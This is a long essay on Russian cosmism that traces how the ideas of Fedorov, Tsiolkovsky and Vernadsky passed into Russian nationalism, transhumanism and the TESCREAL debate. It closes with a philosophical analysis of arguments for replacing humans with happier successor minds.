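In *La philosophie du cosmisme russe*, Gacheva (2018) argues that cosmism's scientific and religious branches have an "essential unity". She says thinkers in both believe that evolution has a direction, and that life, consciousness and human labour work against entropy, the tendency towards disorder. Scientific cosmists write about the noosphere and the regulation of nature, and Gacheva finds corresponding ideas among religious cosmists, such as the union of God and humanity and the belief that history has a justification. She adds that cosmists want science to accept ethical responsibility and art to create life.

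The historians' evidence does not refute Gacheva's grouping. Philosophers call Locke, Berkeley and Hume the British empiricists. The three never used that name for themselves, but the grouping is useful because it identifies something they share. Gacheva can likewise group thinkers who never met. But those thinkers have to share the same ideas, and the ideas should distinguish them from everyone else.

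The first condition is only partly met. Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky all thought reason should direct nature, but the other correspondences Gacheva draws are loose. Vernadsky's noosphere requires only people and their work, unlike a union of God and humanity. Tsiolkovsky wanted science to serve ethics, but he thought it ethical to stop people he considered imperfect from having children. A shared demand for ethical science is only a loose similarity if the thinkers disagree about whom science should benefit.

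The second condition is harder to meet. Heller (2018), in *« Cosmisme russe » et modernisme cosmiste*, puts Fedorov at the centre of cosmism but suggests reading it alongside German nature philosophy, French theories of evolution and English-language futurology. Even the e-flux essay, which treats cosmism as a single trend founded by Fedorov, describes the Russian form as one variation of an international cosmism. If so, the ideas these thinkers share tie them to their period more than to a distinctly Russian tradition.

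George Young takes a position close to Gacheva's. The subtitle of his 2012 book refers to "Nikolai Fedorov and His Followers", and he traces the movement to the present, through museums and research centres to neo-Eurasianists and scientific immortalists. "Followers" is accurate for Gorsky's circle in the 1920s and for Semenova and Gacheva, who edited Fedorov. These people, but not Tsiolkovsky or Vernadsky, belong to a tradition in the ordinary sense, though the police broke it up in the 1930s and it had to start again from the books.

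Readers with no stake in this dispute still find the label useful. Tumarkina (2020) compares Hagemeister, Young and Groys in an article on Western interpretations of cosmism, and connects cosmism's growing popularity in the West with growing awareness of threats to the Earth and humanity. Someone worried about the climate may find Vernadsky helpful whether or not he belonged to a movement.

### A national idea

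Cosmism attracted Soviet officers and officials as well as philosophers. According to The Conversation, Lieutenant-General Alexey Savin, who from 1989 ran a secret unit studying military uses of the paranormal, read Vernadsky and devised a science of the extraterrestrial world he called "noocosmology". In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council and a former head of the KGB's analytical department, proposed basing the country's national identity on cosmism.

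The collapse of the Soviet Union and its official ideology helps to explain cosmism's appeal. Cosmism offered a great purpose for which Russia could claim credit, and it was compatible with both the Church and the space programme. In 1998, a year of financial crisis, the cosmist L. V. Leskov wrote that the tradition to which Tsiolkovsky belonged could be the basis of a "national revival". Siddiqi calls the connection between Russian identity and humanity's place in the cosmos seemingly oxymoronic. Fedorov's common task was an odd basis for a distinct national identity because it was meant for all people.

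Not all nationalists welcomed cosmism. In 1992 Aleksandr Dugin, who later became the best-known advocate of Eurasianism, attacked it in a French journal as an ideological conspiracy, the occult shadow of Soviet Marxism. The same year Gulyga, Semenova's co-editor, praised it as the philosophy of the future.

Cosmism's most determined political sponsor has been the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 that has received some of its funding from the presidential administration. About fifty academics, journalists, politicians, clergy and former soldiers belong to it. Its president, the novelist Aleksandr Prokhanov, edits the far-right newspaper *Zavtra*. He coined the term "Cosmism-Leninism" and argues that Lenin's dream of industrialisation came from the Russian cosmists.

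No good evidence supports this claim. Fedorov's book hardly circulated, and the Soviet state imprisoned or shot several of his followers. But the claim is politically useful because it joins Orthodox, tsarist Russia to the Soviet Union in one continuous story. The club calls its ideology "technocratic traditionalism", meaning advanced technology combined with religious conservatism under an authoritarian state.

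The Conversation reports that leading figures increasingly share this vision. The air force named a bomber "Izborsk" after the club in 2014, and Prokhanov presented a film about the vision in the Russian parliament in 2019. Valery Zorkin, president of the Constitutional Court, quoted Gulyga at a legal forum in 2019 and suggested reading the "common destiny" in Russia's constitution more broadly, as universal salvation. These examples show that cosmism is respectable among powerful people, but not that it has changed a law or a budget.

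### Against transhumanism

The Izborsky Club devoted the November 2020 issue of its journal to the opposition between cosmism and transhumanism. According to the club, transhumanism descends from a belief in evolutionary progress, and transhumanists want to free individuals from human nature by merging them with machines. Cosmists, it says, want to make humanity more spiritual and take the Bible's promise of resurrection literally. The club uses "transhumanism" very broadly, to cover Elon Musk, feminism, globalisation and even sustainable development, which a Russian presidential decree of 1996 had identified with Vernadsky's noosphere.

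Russian nationalist writers were still attacking transhumanism in 2026. Dmitry Meleshin's (2026) article on robots in *Zavtra* begins with the sixtieth anniversary of Luna 9, the Soviet probe that made the first soft landing on the Moon. He thinks robots would be useful in space, but accuses Western laboratories of trying to erase the boundary between humans, animals and machines. He points out that the MIT Media Lab opened in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and, in his view, the Soviet alternative began to disappear. The shared date is not evidence of a connection. Meleshin mainly contrasts Soviet technology with Western technology and says little about religion.

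Boris Akimov made a more philosophical complaint in August 2026 in *Vzglyad*, a pro-Kremlin online newspaper. In *How Humanity Will Defeat Death*, he describes a manager at a Russian bank who seriously expected to live to 200, and blames ideas that have spread from Western writers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He notes that world life expectancy rose by only about six years between 1990 and 2020, and says this has little to do with living for ever. He ridicules the hope of moving a whole family's minds onto a server, and says that Russian thought about life and death is on an entirely different level.

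Vladimir Putin has expressed hopes similar to the bank manager's. In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up his interpreter telling the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even achieve immortality. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject. The remarks were about extending the lives of the living, which is much closer to what Akimov mocks than to Fedorov's duty to the dead.

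### Which cosmist?

Whether cosmism differs from transhumanism depends on the cosmist. The Izborsky Club's description of cosmism best fits Fedorov, an Orthodox believer who wanted to save everyone together instead of freeing individuals one at a time. His goal does differ from a wealthy person's plan to live to 200.

But the club is wrong if it means that cosmists would leave the human body alone, since Fedorov and Muravyov both wanted science to redesign it. Akimov's scorn for using technology to defeat death would also apply to Fedorov, who wanted to defeat it through science.

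Vernadsky does not fit the club's account well, since he proposed no resurrection and took his best-known term from France. His belief in freedom of thought is also hard to reconcile with the authoritarian modernisation the club recommends.

Claims about cosmism as a whole are therefore reliable only if they are very general, such as that reason should direct nature. Claims about death, God or the value of each person have to name the thinker. Fedorov, for example, wanted to save every human being, but Tsiolkovsky did not. The club argues that believing in evolutionary progress makes someone a transhumanist. By that definition, Tsiolkovsky, the national hero of Russian spaceflight, belongs on the Western side.

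## How cosmist ideas reached transhumanism, 1957–2026

The Izborsky Club sets cosmism against transhumanism, but some Western transhumanists claim Fedorov as an ancestor. That claim could mean three different things.

The claim that cosmist ideas reached transhumanism could mean that someone read Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky or Vernadsky, or learned from someone who had, and formed their own ideas as a result. Citations, letters or dated reading notes would show this kind of influence. The claim could also mean adoption, in which people who already hold a view discover an earlier thinker who shared it and name him as a forerunner. In that case, the citations begin well after the movement does. Or it could mean only that later thinkers arrived at similar ideas independently, which is likely when they name other sources or when the idea is older than the cosmists. There is evidence for all three, but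 the clearest cases of influence are Russian.

### Teilhard and Huxley

The best-known proposed route starts in Paris in the 1920s. Teilhard de Chardin knew Vernadsky's lectures on geochemistry. Teilhard later befriended the English biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name.

Vernadsky could have agreed with much of Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted in 2015). Huxley wrote that after a billion years of evolution the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. He described humanity as "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a job it can't refuse. He thought that most people use only a fraction of their abilities and wanted scientists to explore the rest, including the capacity for mystical ecstasy. He hoped the whole species would transcend itself, with "man remaining man", and suggested "transhumanism" as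 a name for this belief.

Huxley's essay mentions neither Teilhard nor any Russian. The two men met in 1946, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's main book. But Huxley had been writing about evolutionary progress since the early 1920s, so their friendship does not show that he got the idea from Teilhard. Teilhard credited Huxley with the expression that man is evolution become conscious of itself.

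Vernadsky taught neither active resurrection nor that atoms can feel, so Teilhard can't have passed on either of these ideas from him, even if he passed on others. Huxley divided our "cosmic duty" into a duty to ourselves, to develop and enjoy our capacities, and a duty to others. The duty to others covered the community, future generations and the advancement of the species, but he did not mention the dead.

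The link between Huxley and the later movement is also weak. Max More, a British-born philosopher who moved to California, set out modern transhumanism in a 1990 essay. More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013) that the movement coined the word independently and that Huxley's use came to light only years later. He has a stake in this claim, but people could easily have invented the word more than once. Dante had written *transumanare*, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* traces the English term to a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall, seventeen years before Huxley's essay.

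### The English-language movement

If cosmism had shaped the English-language movement, the movement's founders would have had good reason to mention it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, looked widely for forerunners in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The paper begins with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who sought a herb of immortality, and includes the alchemists, Francis Bacon, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could spend a century in a cask of Madeira and then wake up to see America. Neither the paper nor its edited 2011 reprint mentions Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky or Vernadsky. Teilhard appears only as a forerunner of the physicist Frank Tipler, and Bostrom adds that these ideas have not caught on among transhumanists.

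Eight years later, More does include Fedorov, calling him "one of the more interesting precursors". He summarises Fedorov's hopes for immortality, resurrection and the settlement of space and the oceans. He also lists Bogdanov among early figures who may have had an indirect influence. But he does not say that any founder of the movement had read either man, and he warns readers to distinguish precursors from early transhumanists.

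Interest in Russian cosmism grew between the two histories, which fits the difference between them. e-flux's *No Man's Space* describes cosmism as a niche topic until the end of the 2000s, when transhumanists and other techno-optimists became more interested in it. George Young's history of the cosmists came out in 2012, when the English-language transhumanist movement was already more than twenty years old. Transhumanists therefore seem to have adopted cosmism after their own movement had formed.

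Transhumanists may have read Fedorov even though Bostrom does not mention him. An English selection of Fedorov's writings came out in 1990, and Charles Tandy and R. Michael Perry, who wrote his entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both support cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom names Alexander Chislenko, who grew up in the Soviet Union, as one of the more thoughtful regulars around the extropians' mailing list. Extropianism was More's version of transhumanism, which stressed boundless expansion and self-transformation. If Chislenko or anyone else introduced Fedorov on the list in the 1990s, its old messages would mention him.

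Many of the ideas that transhumanists share with the cosmists have other sources. The French philosopher Condorcet speculated in 1795, 34 years before Fedorov was born, that the human lifespan might lengthen without any fixed limit. Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched cryonics in the 1960s, traced his inspiration to an American science-fiction story of 1931. In 1929, the British physicist J. D. Bernal proposed that people live in artificial globes in space. Tsiolkovsky had already imagined similar settlements. Bernal was a communist interested in Soviet science, so he may have heard of Tsiolkovsky, but neither Bostrom nor More reports that he had.

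A common source would also explain some of the likeness. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks* examines the Christian influence on cosmism and on longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Christians had long expected history to end with the defeat of death. Someone in Moscow or California who lost that faith but kept the hope could have turned to science without knowing that others had done the same.

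### Russian transhumanists

There is direct evidence of influence in Russia. Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and global catastrophes, developed a theory of resurrection with Maxim Chernyakov of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, an activist group dating from the early 2000s. Their paper *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* cites Fedorov's *The Philosophy of the Common Task* and thanks Anastasia Gacheva, the leading living editor of his work, for inspiration and comments. But they take cryonics from Ettinger and much of the rest of the theory from English-language writers on computers and physics.

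The most publicised Russian project shows why nationality alone proves little about cosmist influence. In 2011 Dmitry Itskov, who had made his money in internet media, launched the 2045 Initiative, a plan to achieve immortality in four stages. By 2020 people would control a robot body by thought. By 2025 surgeons would be able to transplant a human brain into an artificial body. By 2035 a person's mind would be transferred to an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies made of light. The 2025 deadline passed without a brain transplant.

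The last stage resembles the radiant humanity that Chizhevsky attributed to Tsiolkovsky. This counts as influence only if Itskov or his advisers took the idea from there, and it could also have come from science fiction, where holograms are common. The plan has even less in common with Fedorov's, because all four stages are for people who are alive when the technology arrives.

### Goertzel's new cosmism

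Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, traced his ideas to Russian cosmism and also adopted its name. He popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. The publisher of Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) says the book gives cosmism "new life and a new twist". The publisher also wrongly says that Tsiolkovsky and other Russian cosmists introduced the term "cosmism" around 1900, though none of them used it of themselves.

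The twist is considerable. An interview in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) describes modern cosmism as "just transhumanism plus some other ideas". The main addition is scale, since Goertzel wants to re-engineer the whole universe as well as humanity. He hopes for what he calls scientific "future magic", technologies that could alter the basic fabric of reality. Fedorov also wanted to rebuild the universe, but mainly so that everyone who had died could live in it. (Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, separately uses "Cosmist" for people who favour building godlike machines.)

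The manifesto includes ten "cosmist convictions", written mostly by Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and writer. One is that people will eventually resurrect the dead by copying them into the future. Goertzel's version of cosmism therefore still includes resurrection, but as one prediction among many, alongside mind uploading and travel to the stars.

Prisco has stayed much closer to Fedorov and considers himself a follower. In *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (2015), he repeats George Young's description of Fedorov as a man with "a twenty-first century mind and a medieval heart". He also recommends George Carey's film about Fedorov, which he says shows how Fedorov's ideas inspired Russian scientists and gave the space programme its mystique. The memoirs of Soviet engineers do not support that story, but it appeals to people who want an intellectual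 ancestor with practical achievements.

Prisco accepts that the necessary science may be thousands of years away, but this does not worry him because the dead will not notice the wait. That is true if death is like dreamless sleep. It is less comfort to a daughter who misses her father, and none to someone who believes, as Fedorov did, that the living have an unfulfilled duty to resurrect the dead.

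### Believers and artists

Religious transhumanists have also claimed Fedorov. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* calls his cosmism "a direct precursor to modern transhumanism". It is fair to call it a precursor, but nobody has shown that a chain of readers connects him to the movement's founders, as "direct" would require. The association's *Julian Huxley* also names Huxley among the founders of its tradition, so the association evidently chooses its ancestors for their ideas.

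Mormons came to believe in a duty to the dead independently of Fedorov. Since 1840 they have performed baptisms on behalf of people who died without one, and they research their family trees partly to find relatives who need it. They believe that the living and the dead cannot reach perfection without each other. This is very close to Fedorov's teaching about ancestors, but the baptisms began eleven years before he had his idea. More suggests that Mormonism also suits transhumanists because it lets humans rise to a more godlike level instead of dividing them sharply from God.

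In 2013, Max More knew of very few Christian transhumanists. They have since formed an association, and a Christian transhumanist website has reading notes on Young's history of the cosmists, including his view that "active evolution" is the defining feature of cosmist thought. They too found Fedorov through a book about him, after they had become transhumanists.

The revival in the art world began separately. Monoskop's *Nikolai Fedorov* lists a German anthology, *Die Neue Menschheit* (The New Humanity), which Boris Groys edited with Michael Hagemeister in 2005. Anton Vidokle, an artist and the founder of e-flux, made three films about cosmism between 2014 and 2017, and Groys's English anthology *Russian Cosmism* came out in 2018. Its selection is unusual, with one four-page text by Fedorov and three texts by the Biocosmist leader Svyatogor that fill 32 pages.

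Artists have also repeated some of the legends. The e-flux *Editorial—Russian Cosmism* calls Tsiolkovsky Fedorov's "library pupil" and argues that cosmism never resolved its contradictions because Stalin's regime killed or exiled the cosmists. The regime did kill or exile several lesser figures, but not Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky or Vernadsky.

One e-flux essay from this revival calls the cosmists irritating because they relied on assumptions that have since lost support, including a rigid Christian view of ethics and gender, the belief that humans have dominion over the planet, and the idea that all nations must unite against death and nature. Groys, by contrast, takes seriously Fedorov's complaint that progress does nothing for the people who suffered for it. Few other modern readers have given that argument so much weight.

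### The C in TESCREAL

Since 2023, many people have come across the word "cosmism" in the acronym "TESCREAL". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to surpass humans fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason with fewer errors, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

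Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" to mean Goertzel's version. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents on the website of Gebru's research institute, they examine why AGI became such a dominant goal and argue that the values behind it are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they add that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain. Another argument in the abstract, which does not depend on the movement's history, is that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it is not a defined system with a specific use.

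Huxley provides some support for the claim about eugenics. He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and he wrote in his essay on transhumanism that society must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity". But a movement can use a eugenicist's word without sharing his views, and according to More, this one did not get the word from Huxley. Bostrom describes how American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, and writes that transhumanists condemn coercive and racist programmes of this kind. To show that eugenicist attitudes persist anyway, Gebru and Torres need evidence of what people in these movements believe now, which the movements' intellectual ancestry cannot provide.

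None of this applies to the Russian cosmists. Tsiolkovsky was a eugenicist, but he does not belong to an Anglo-American tradition, and Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone, including people whom eugenicists would have prevented from being born. Anyone who takes the C in TESCREAL to mean Russian cosmism will blame Fedorov for views he would have hated.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to several of these movements, replied to Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan agrees that the label identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both think minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats argue bitterly but agree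 on elections and free speech.

Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. This is a good objection to using the acronym to describe a person. Globaia's simplified guide to the paper for general readers includes the same warning and says that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. Brennan also calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism". If so, the C adds little to the acronym beyond including Goertzel.

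*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own work. It argues that their attack on millenarianism, the expectation of a coming paradise, echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. That may be right, but an argument's origin does not show that it is wrong, whether the argument is Gebru and Torres's or one they criticize.

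Other writers make stronger claims about the Russians themselves. Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment* likens today's accelerationists, who want technology to develop as fast as possible, to the early Soviet cosmists, and predicts that powerful people will take over the accelerationists' visions too. This comparison requires only a resemblance. Genovese, in a chapter on American reactionaries, makes a causal claim, that Fedorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present". That claim needs evidence that investors and engineers got their desire for immortality and rockets from Fedorov, since they had plenty of nearer sources, from Condorcet to science fiction.

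### From particles to information

Turchin's work on resurrection is the clearest case of Fedorov's influence. Turchin shares Fedorov's goal of resurrecting the dead, but looks for information about them instead of their particles. If only the arrangement of the particles matters, a record of it would be enough. That record can survive without the original material, as the text of a letter survives if someone copies it before the paper burns.

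Cryonicists applied this idea to death. In 1992 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, argued that a person is finally dead only when no possible technology could recover the information in their brain. By this standard, a frozen patient might still be alive, while someone whose brain has burned is dead. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that information about a person might also survive outside the brain, in DNA, documents and other people's memories, so even cremation might not be final.

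They leave open whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, though scientists could in principle measure how closely the new mind resembles the old one. Identity may need something besides information, such as an unbroken physical process. If so, they suggest, someone might keep the process going outside the brain, as people have kept a flame from the fires of Hiroshima burning in candles. They advise preserving anything that might turn out to matter.

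Turchin and Chernyakov sort the proposed methods of resurrection into seven groups. They begin with preparations a living person can make, such as cryonics or recording one's life in detail. They then cover reconstruction by a superintelligent AI, discoveries in physics that might allow time travel, and partial substitutes such as clones, chatbots and museums. They end with religious hopes such as reincarnation. None of the methods for bringing back a whole person works today. Turchin and Chernyakov rate cryonics as the most likely to succeed because it requires the fewest assumptions.

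Chatbots have changed the most since Turchin and Chernyakov wrote. The two describe an app that imitated a dead entrepreneur, Roman Mazurenko, and remark that such programs mostly produce nonsense. Current language models can imitate a person's style convincingly from old messages. But Turchin and Chernyakov class such imitation as reproducing someone's behaviour without their inner life, and better imitation does not change that classification.

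### Simulating everyone who ever lived

The method closest to Fedorov's ambition is what Turchin calls a resurrection simulation, a computer model of the whole of human history that is accurate enough to contain the people who lived in it. It would work roughly like this:

1. An AI gathers every surviving trace of the past. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, lists internet archives, DNA samples, photographs, videos, texts and living people's memories, along with whatever advanced archaeology can find.
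2. For each person, the AI starts with their DNA and simulates their growth in the conditions in which they actually grew up.
3. It compares the result with the known facts of that person's life and corrects the simulation where they disagree. Because people affect one another, it has to do this for everybody together.
4. It moves the finished person out of the simulated past. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *You only live twice*, Turchin imagines a personal afterlife that matches what each of them expected.

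The computing would take a large part of the Sun's energy, which the AI would collect with a swarm of structures around the star. That is an enormous engineering problem, but the main physical obstacle is that most of the information is gone or out of reach.

DNA contains only a small part of the information the AI would need. A human genome holds about six billion bits. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between its cells, so recording one bit for each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Experience shaped many of those connections, and most people who ever lived left no record of their experience. A peasant who died in 1700, for example, may have left some bones and three lines in a parish register.

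If 300 independent yes-or-no facts about the peasant are missing, such as whether she liked her brother or feared dogs, then 2³⁰⁰ different people fit the evidence. That is about 10⁹⁰, while the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A faster computer would not help, because the evidence is not enough to identify the right one. Turchin and Chernyakov accept that uncertainty grows exponentially as one goes back, and that before some date in the past the simulation will not be good enough.

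Turchin and Chernyakov also mention that, as far as physicists know, information is never destroyed at the most basic level. In principle, then, someone who knew the exact present state of everything could calculate the past. But much of the information they would need has left the Earth as light and heat. Light that left Moscow on the day Fedorov died is now nearly 123 light years away, and a probe could never catch up with it, because nothing travels faster than light. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that black holes might bend some of it back towards us. The nearest known black hole is over 1,500 light years away, so the light from 1903 would return after the year 4900, and it would be hopelessly faint.

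Their most ingenious answer is to fill the gaps at random. Suppose the records show only that a man's surname was either Smith or Simpson. The AI lets a quantum event decide. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, the world then splits, and each name occurs in half of the resulting branches. Smith, who really lived in this world, seems to have lost half of his existence. But if another world differs only in that the man was called Simpson, an AI there will have the same records and choose at random in the same way. The two worlds began with one Smith and one Simpson. Together they now have two half-weight branches for each man, so neither has lost anything overall.

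The sum is correct, but it depends on the other worlds existing and on AIs in them making the same choice without any contact with ours. Even then, in half of the branches Smith's daughter gets a stranger who resembles her father, while he wakes up in a world where his daughter never lived. With 300 gaps, practically every family would receive a stranger, whereas Fedorov wanted children to restore their own parents.

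The simulation also raises moral objections. An accurate model of the fourteenth century includes the Black Death, and if the simulated people are conscious, they will suffer it. Turchin recognises unnecessary suffering and the lack of consent as problems. They would have been decisive for Fedorov, who wanted to rescue the victims of history, because this method would first make those victims suffer again.

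### What became of the duty

Many of the versions of Fedorov's argument that reached English-speaking transhumanists left out its central premise, that the living owe their lives to the dead and have to repay them. More's summary of Fedorov includes the resurrection of everyone who has ever died but not the debt that made it obligatory. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom prints after his history, mentions moral responsibilities towards future generations but does not mention past generations.

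Transhumanism could not simply add this debt to its principles, because the debt conflicts with its other commitments. More's principles begin with perpetual progress and include self-direction, the freedom of each person to choose their own path. Fedorov condemned progress and wanted everyone to pursue only the common task. A transhumanist can admire his hope of defeating death, but would have to give up commitments like these to share his reason for it.

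Turchin and Chernyakov discuss how to raise the dead and set aside the question of why anyone should. They do list who might want to, and the motives they give are all wishes or purposes rather than debts owed to the dead. A friendly superintelligence might think resurrection is good, another AI might want an exact model of its own past, relatives might miss someone they loved, and a person might arrange for their own return.

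Turchin and Chernyakov's practical advice follows the same pattern. They tell readers to sign a cryonics contract, start recording their lives, and state in writing that they would like to be revived. People do these things for themselves, and the advice favours the recently dead, who left photographs and emails, over a peasant whose only record is three lines in a register. Fedorov, by contrast, began with the people who had been treated worst in history.

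A wish to bring back the dead is also easier to outweigh than a debt to them. Turchin and Chernyakov say that resurrection requires, among other conditions, that our descendants take an interest in it, and they note that some utilitarians would rather create new people who are better adapted to life and less prone to suffering. If the only aim is to have as much happiness as possible, creating new people may well be the better use of a star's energy. Fedorov could answer that we owe resurrection to the dead and that creating happier people instead would not pay that debt, but someone who wants the dead back only because they would enjoy living again cannot give this answer.

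## Should humans give way to more perfect minds?

Someone who would rather create happy new people than resurrect the dead may also favor replacing the living with happier beings. If a successor mind, biological or artificial, could have a far better life than any human, perhaps humans should give way to it. Tsiolkovsky believed something close to this, while Fedorov opposed it throughout his teaching.

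The case for giving way combines three claims:

1. Successors would be more capable than humans.
2. Their lives would be better than ours, or would count for more.
3. They may therefore replace us.

The claims that a successor is more capable than humans, that its life is better, and that it would be permissible for it to replace us each need a separate argument. Performance tests can show whether it is more capable. A chess program beats every human player, but winning probably does the program no good, so showing that a successor's life is better takes a theory of which things feel and what is good for them. A happy family has no right to a sad family's house, so justifying replacement also takes an argument about what anyone may do to existing people for the sake of others.

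Tsiolkovsky hardly separated the claims, because he assumed that intelligence, happiness and kindness go together. In *Scientific Ethics* he described how kindness develops on a typical planet. The leading species starts by exploiting animals and killing its own kind. As its reason grows, it masters the forces of nature and begins to pity its fellows, and later animals. Finally it learns that harming others means harming itself in a later life.

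Only the last step explains why intelligence should produce kindness, and it depends on the theory of wandering atoms. Without that theory, a very intelligent being might never feel pity.

Even a kind successor might not leave us in peace, because what a kind being does depends on its other beliefs. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) imagines visitors who are more intelligent and more moral than humans. The essay argues that they would almost certainly adopt a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, since humans have already thought of one. Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings are also wiser and kinder than we are, yet they clear inhabited planets because they think it merciful.

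### A machine on Tsiolkovsky's terms

Tsiolkovsky expected perfect beings to come from selective breeding, but he briefly discussed machines in *Theorems of Life*, which describes an animal as a combination of chemistry and mechanism. The chemistry produces feeling, and the mechanism lets others know about it. Bacteria have the chemistry but no brain. A calculating machine has an intricate mechanism but lacks the chemical reactions, so "the life of a machine is weak".

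On these terms, an artificial mind running on computer chips could outthink every human and feel almost nothing. Even a moving account of its happiness would not prove that it was happy, because it would have the part that reports feelings without the part that produces them.

Tsiolkovsky did not explain why feeling should need chemistry, and other passages of the same text suggest that it doesn't. He wrote that the wealth of a spirit depends on its mass and organisation, and a modern data centre has a lot of both. He was also thinking of the machines of the 1920s, which he considered simpler than a mosquito. His remark therefore doesn't rule out artificial minds that feel, especially ones built with a richer chemistry, but we can't assume that his "perfect beings" include computers.

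On Tsiolkovsky's theory, atoms would not notice if unfeeling machines replaced humanity, though one would expect him to call it a catastrophe. An atom's time in a computer would be a gap, like its time in a rock, and its felt life would resume when it reached a happy brain on another planet. He had rejected extinction as a cure for suffering because life would evolve and suffer again, but machines could prevent that for as long as they lasted.

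His premises therefore seem to imply that a planet of unfeeling guards would be better than one of people who are sometimes miserable. He could avoid this conclusion only by insisting that humanity would eventually produce something exceptionally good. He believed it would, but this was the least certain part of his theory.

### Ten billion humans, 100 billion successors

Suppose instead that the successors do feel. There are 10 billion humans with an average welfare of 5, on a scale where a life at zero is no better than never existing. Someone could painlessly replace them with 100 billion successors whose average welfare is 50. The table shows what four views imply about this replacement and two gentler options.

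| | Kill the humans painlessly and replace them | Replace them gradually, as people freely choose not to have children | Keep the humans and add successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Right, if humans use more than 1% of the resources | Good, but slower | Best, if humans use less than 1% |
| Harm needs a victim | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Fedorov's duty to predecessors | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the successors help to raise the dead |
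| Tsiolkovsky's average over brains | Good for the atoms, though he forbade humans to kill one another | Right | Worse than replacement |

The humans have a total welfare of 50 billion, and their successors would have 5,000 billion. If an act is right whenever it produces the greatest total, killing the humans to replace them looks right. Knutsson (2017) calls this kind of case "Suboptimal Earth" and includes sentient machines among the possible replacements. He credits the philosopher Dale Jamieson with stating the replacement argument in 1984, as an objection to utilitarianism.

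This argument works even if the successors are not perfect. If their average welfare were only 0.51, 100 billion of them would still have a total welfare of 51 billion. The total view would then favour replacing us with beings whose lives were about a tenth as good as ours, because there would be more of them.

Killing the humans also has to achieve something that adding successors would not. If there is room for everyone, keeping both groups gives a total of 5,050 billion, compared with 5,000 billion for replacement. Humans reduce the successors' total only when they use resources that successors could use. If humans take 1% of those resources, the successors lose 1% of 5,000 billion, which equals the 50 billion that the humans enjoy. The total view therefore favors keeping the humans if they take less than 1% and killing them if they take more.

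For Tsiolkovsky's wandering atoms, the average matters instead of the total. If all brains are the same size, replacing the humans raises the average from 5 to 50, while keeping both groups gives about 45.9. His theory therefore counts against keeping the humans even when there is plenty of room. But it would also rule out the 100 billion successors at 0.51, however many more of them there were.

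### Killing to prevent suffering, killing to create happiness

Philosophers have used a similar case against negative utilitarianism, the view that our only moral aim should be to minimise suffering. This view implies that someone who could painlessly kill everybody ought to do it. Ingemar Hedenius made the objection in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English three years later. Knutsson answers that ordinary utilitarians cannot consistently raise this objection, because their own theory can also require killing everyone.

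Knutsson thinks the ordinary utilitarian's position is worse in one respect. Suppose the humans' score of 5 is 8 units of happiness minus 3 of suffering, and the successors' score of 50 is 55 minus 5. Replacement then increases total suffering from 30 billion to 500 billion. An ordinary utilitarian would still approve of it, but a negative utilitarian would not. Knutsson finds killing merely to make room for more happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a gunman.

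A utilitarian can reply that nobody will ever be in a position to do this safely. The attempt might fail, and other people have good reason not to cooperate with someone who would kill them to increase total welfare. It may therefore be best to raise people who would never consider it. These points are sensible, but they show only that the killing would rarely be right. Knutsson adds that when this much welfare is at stake, a utilitarian has more reason than usual to do the calculation.

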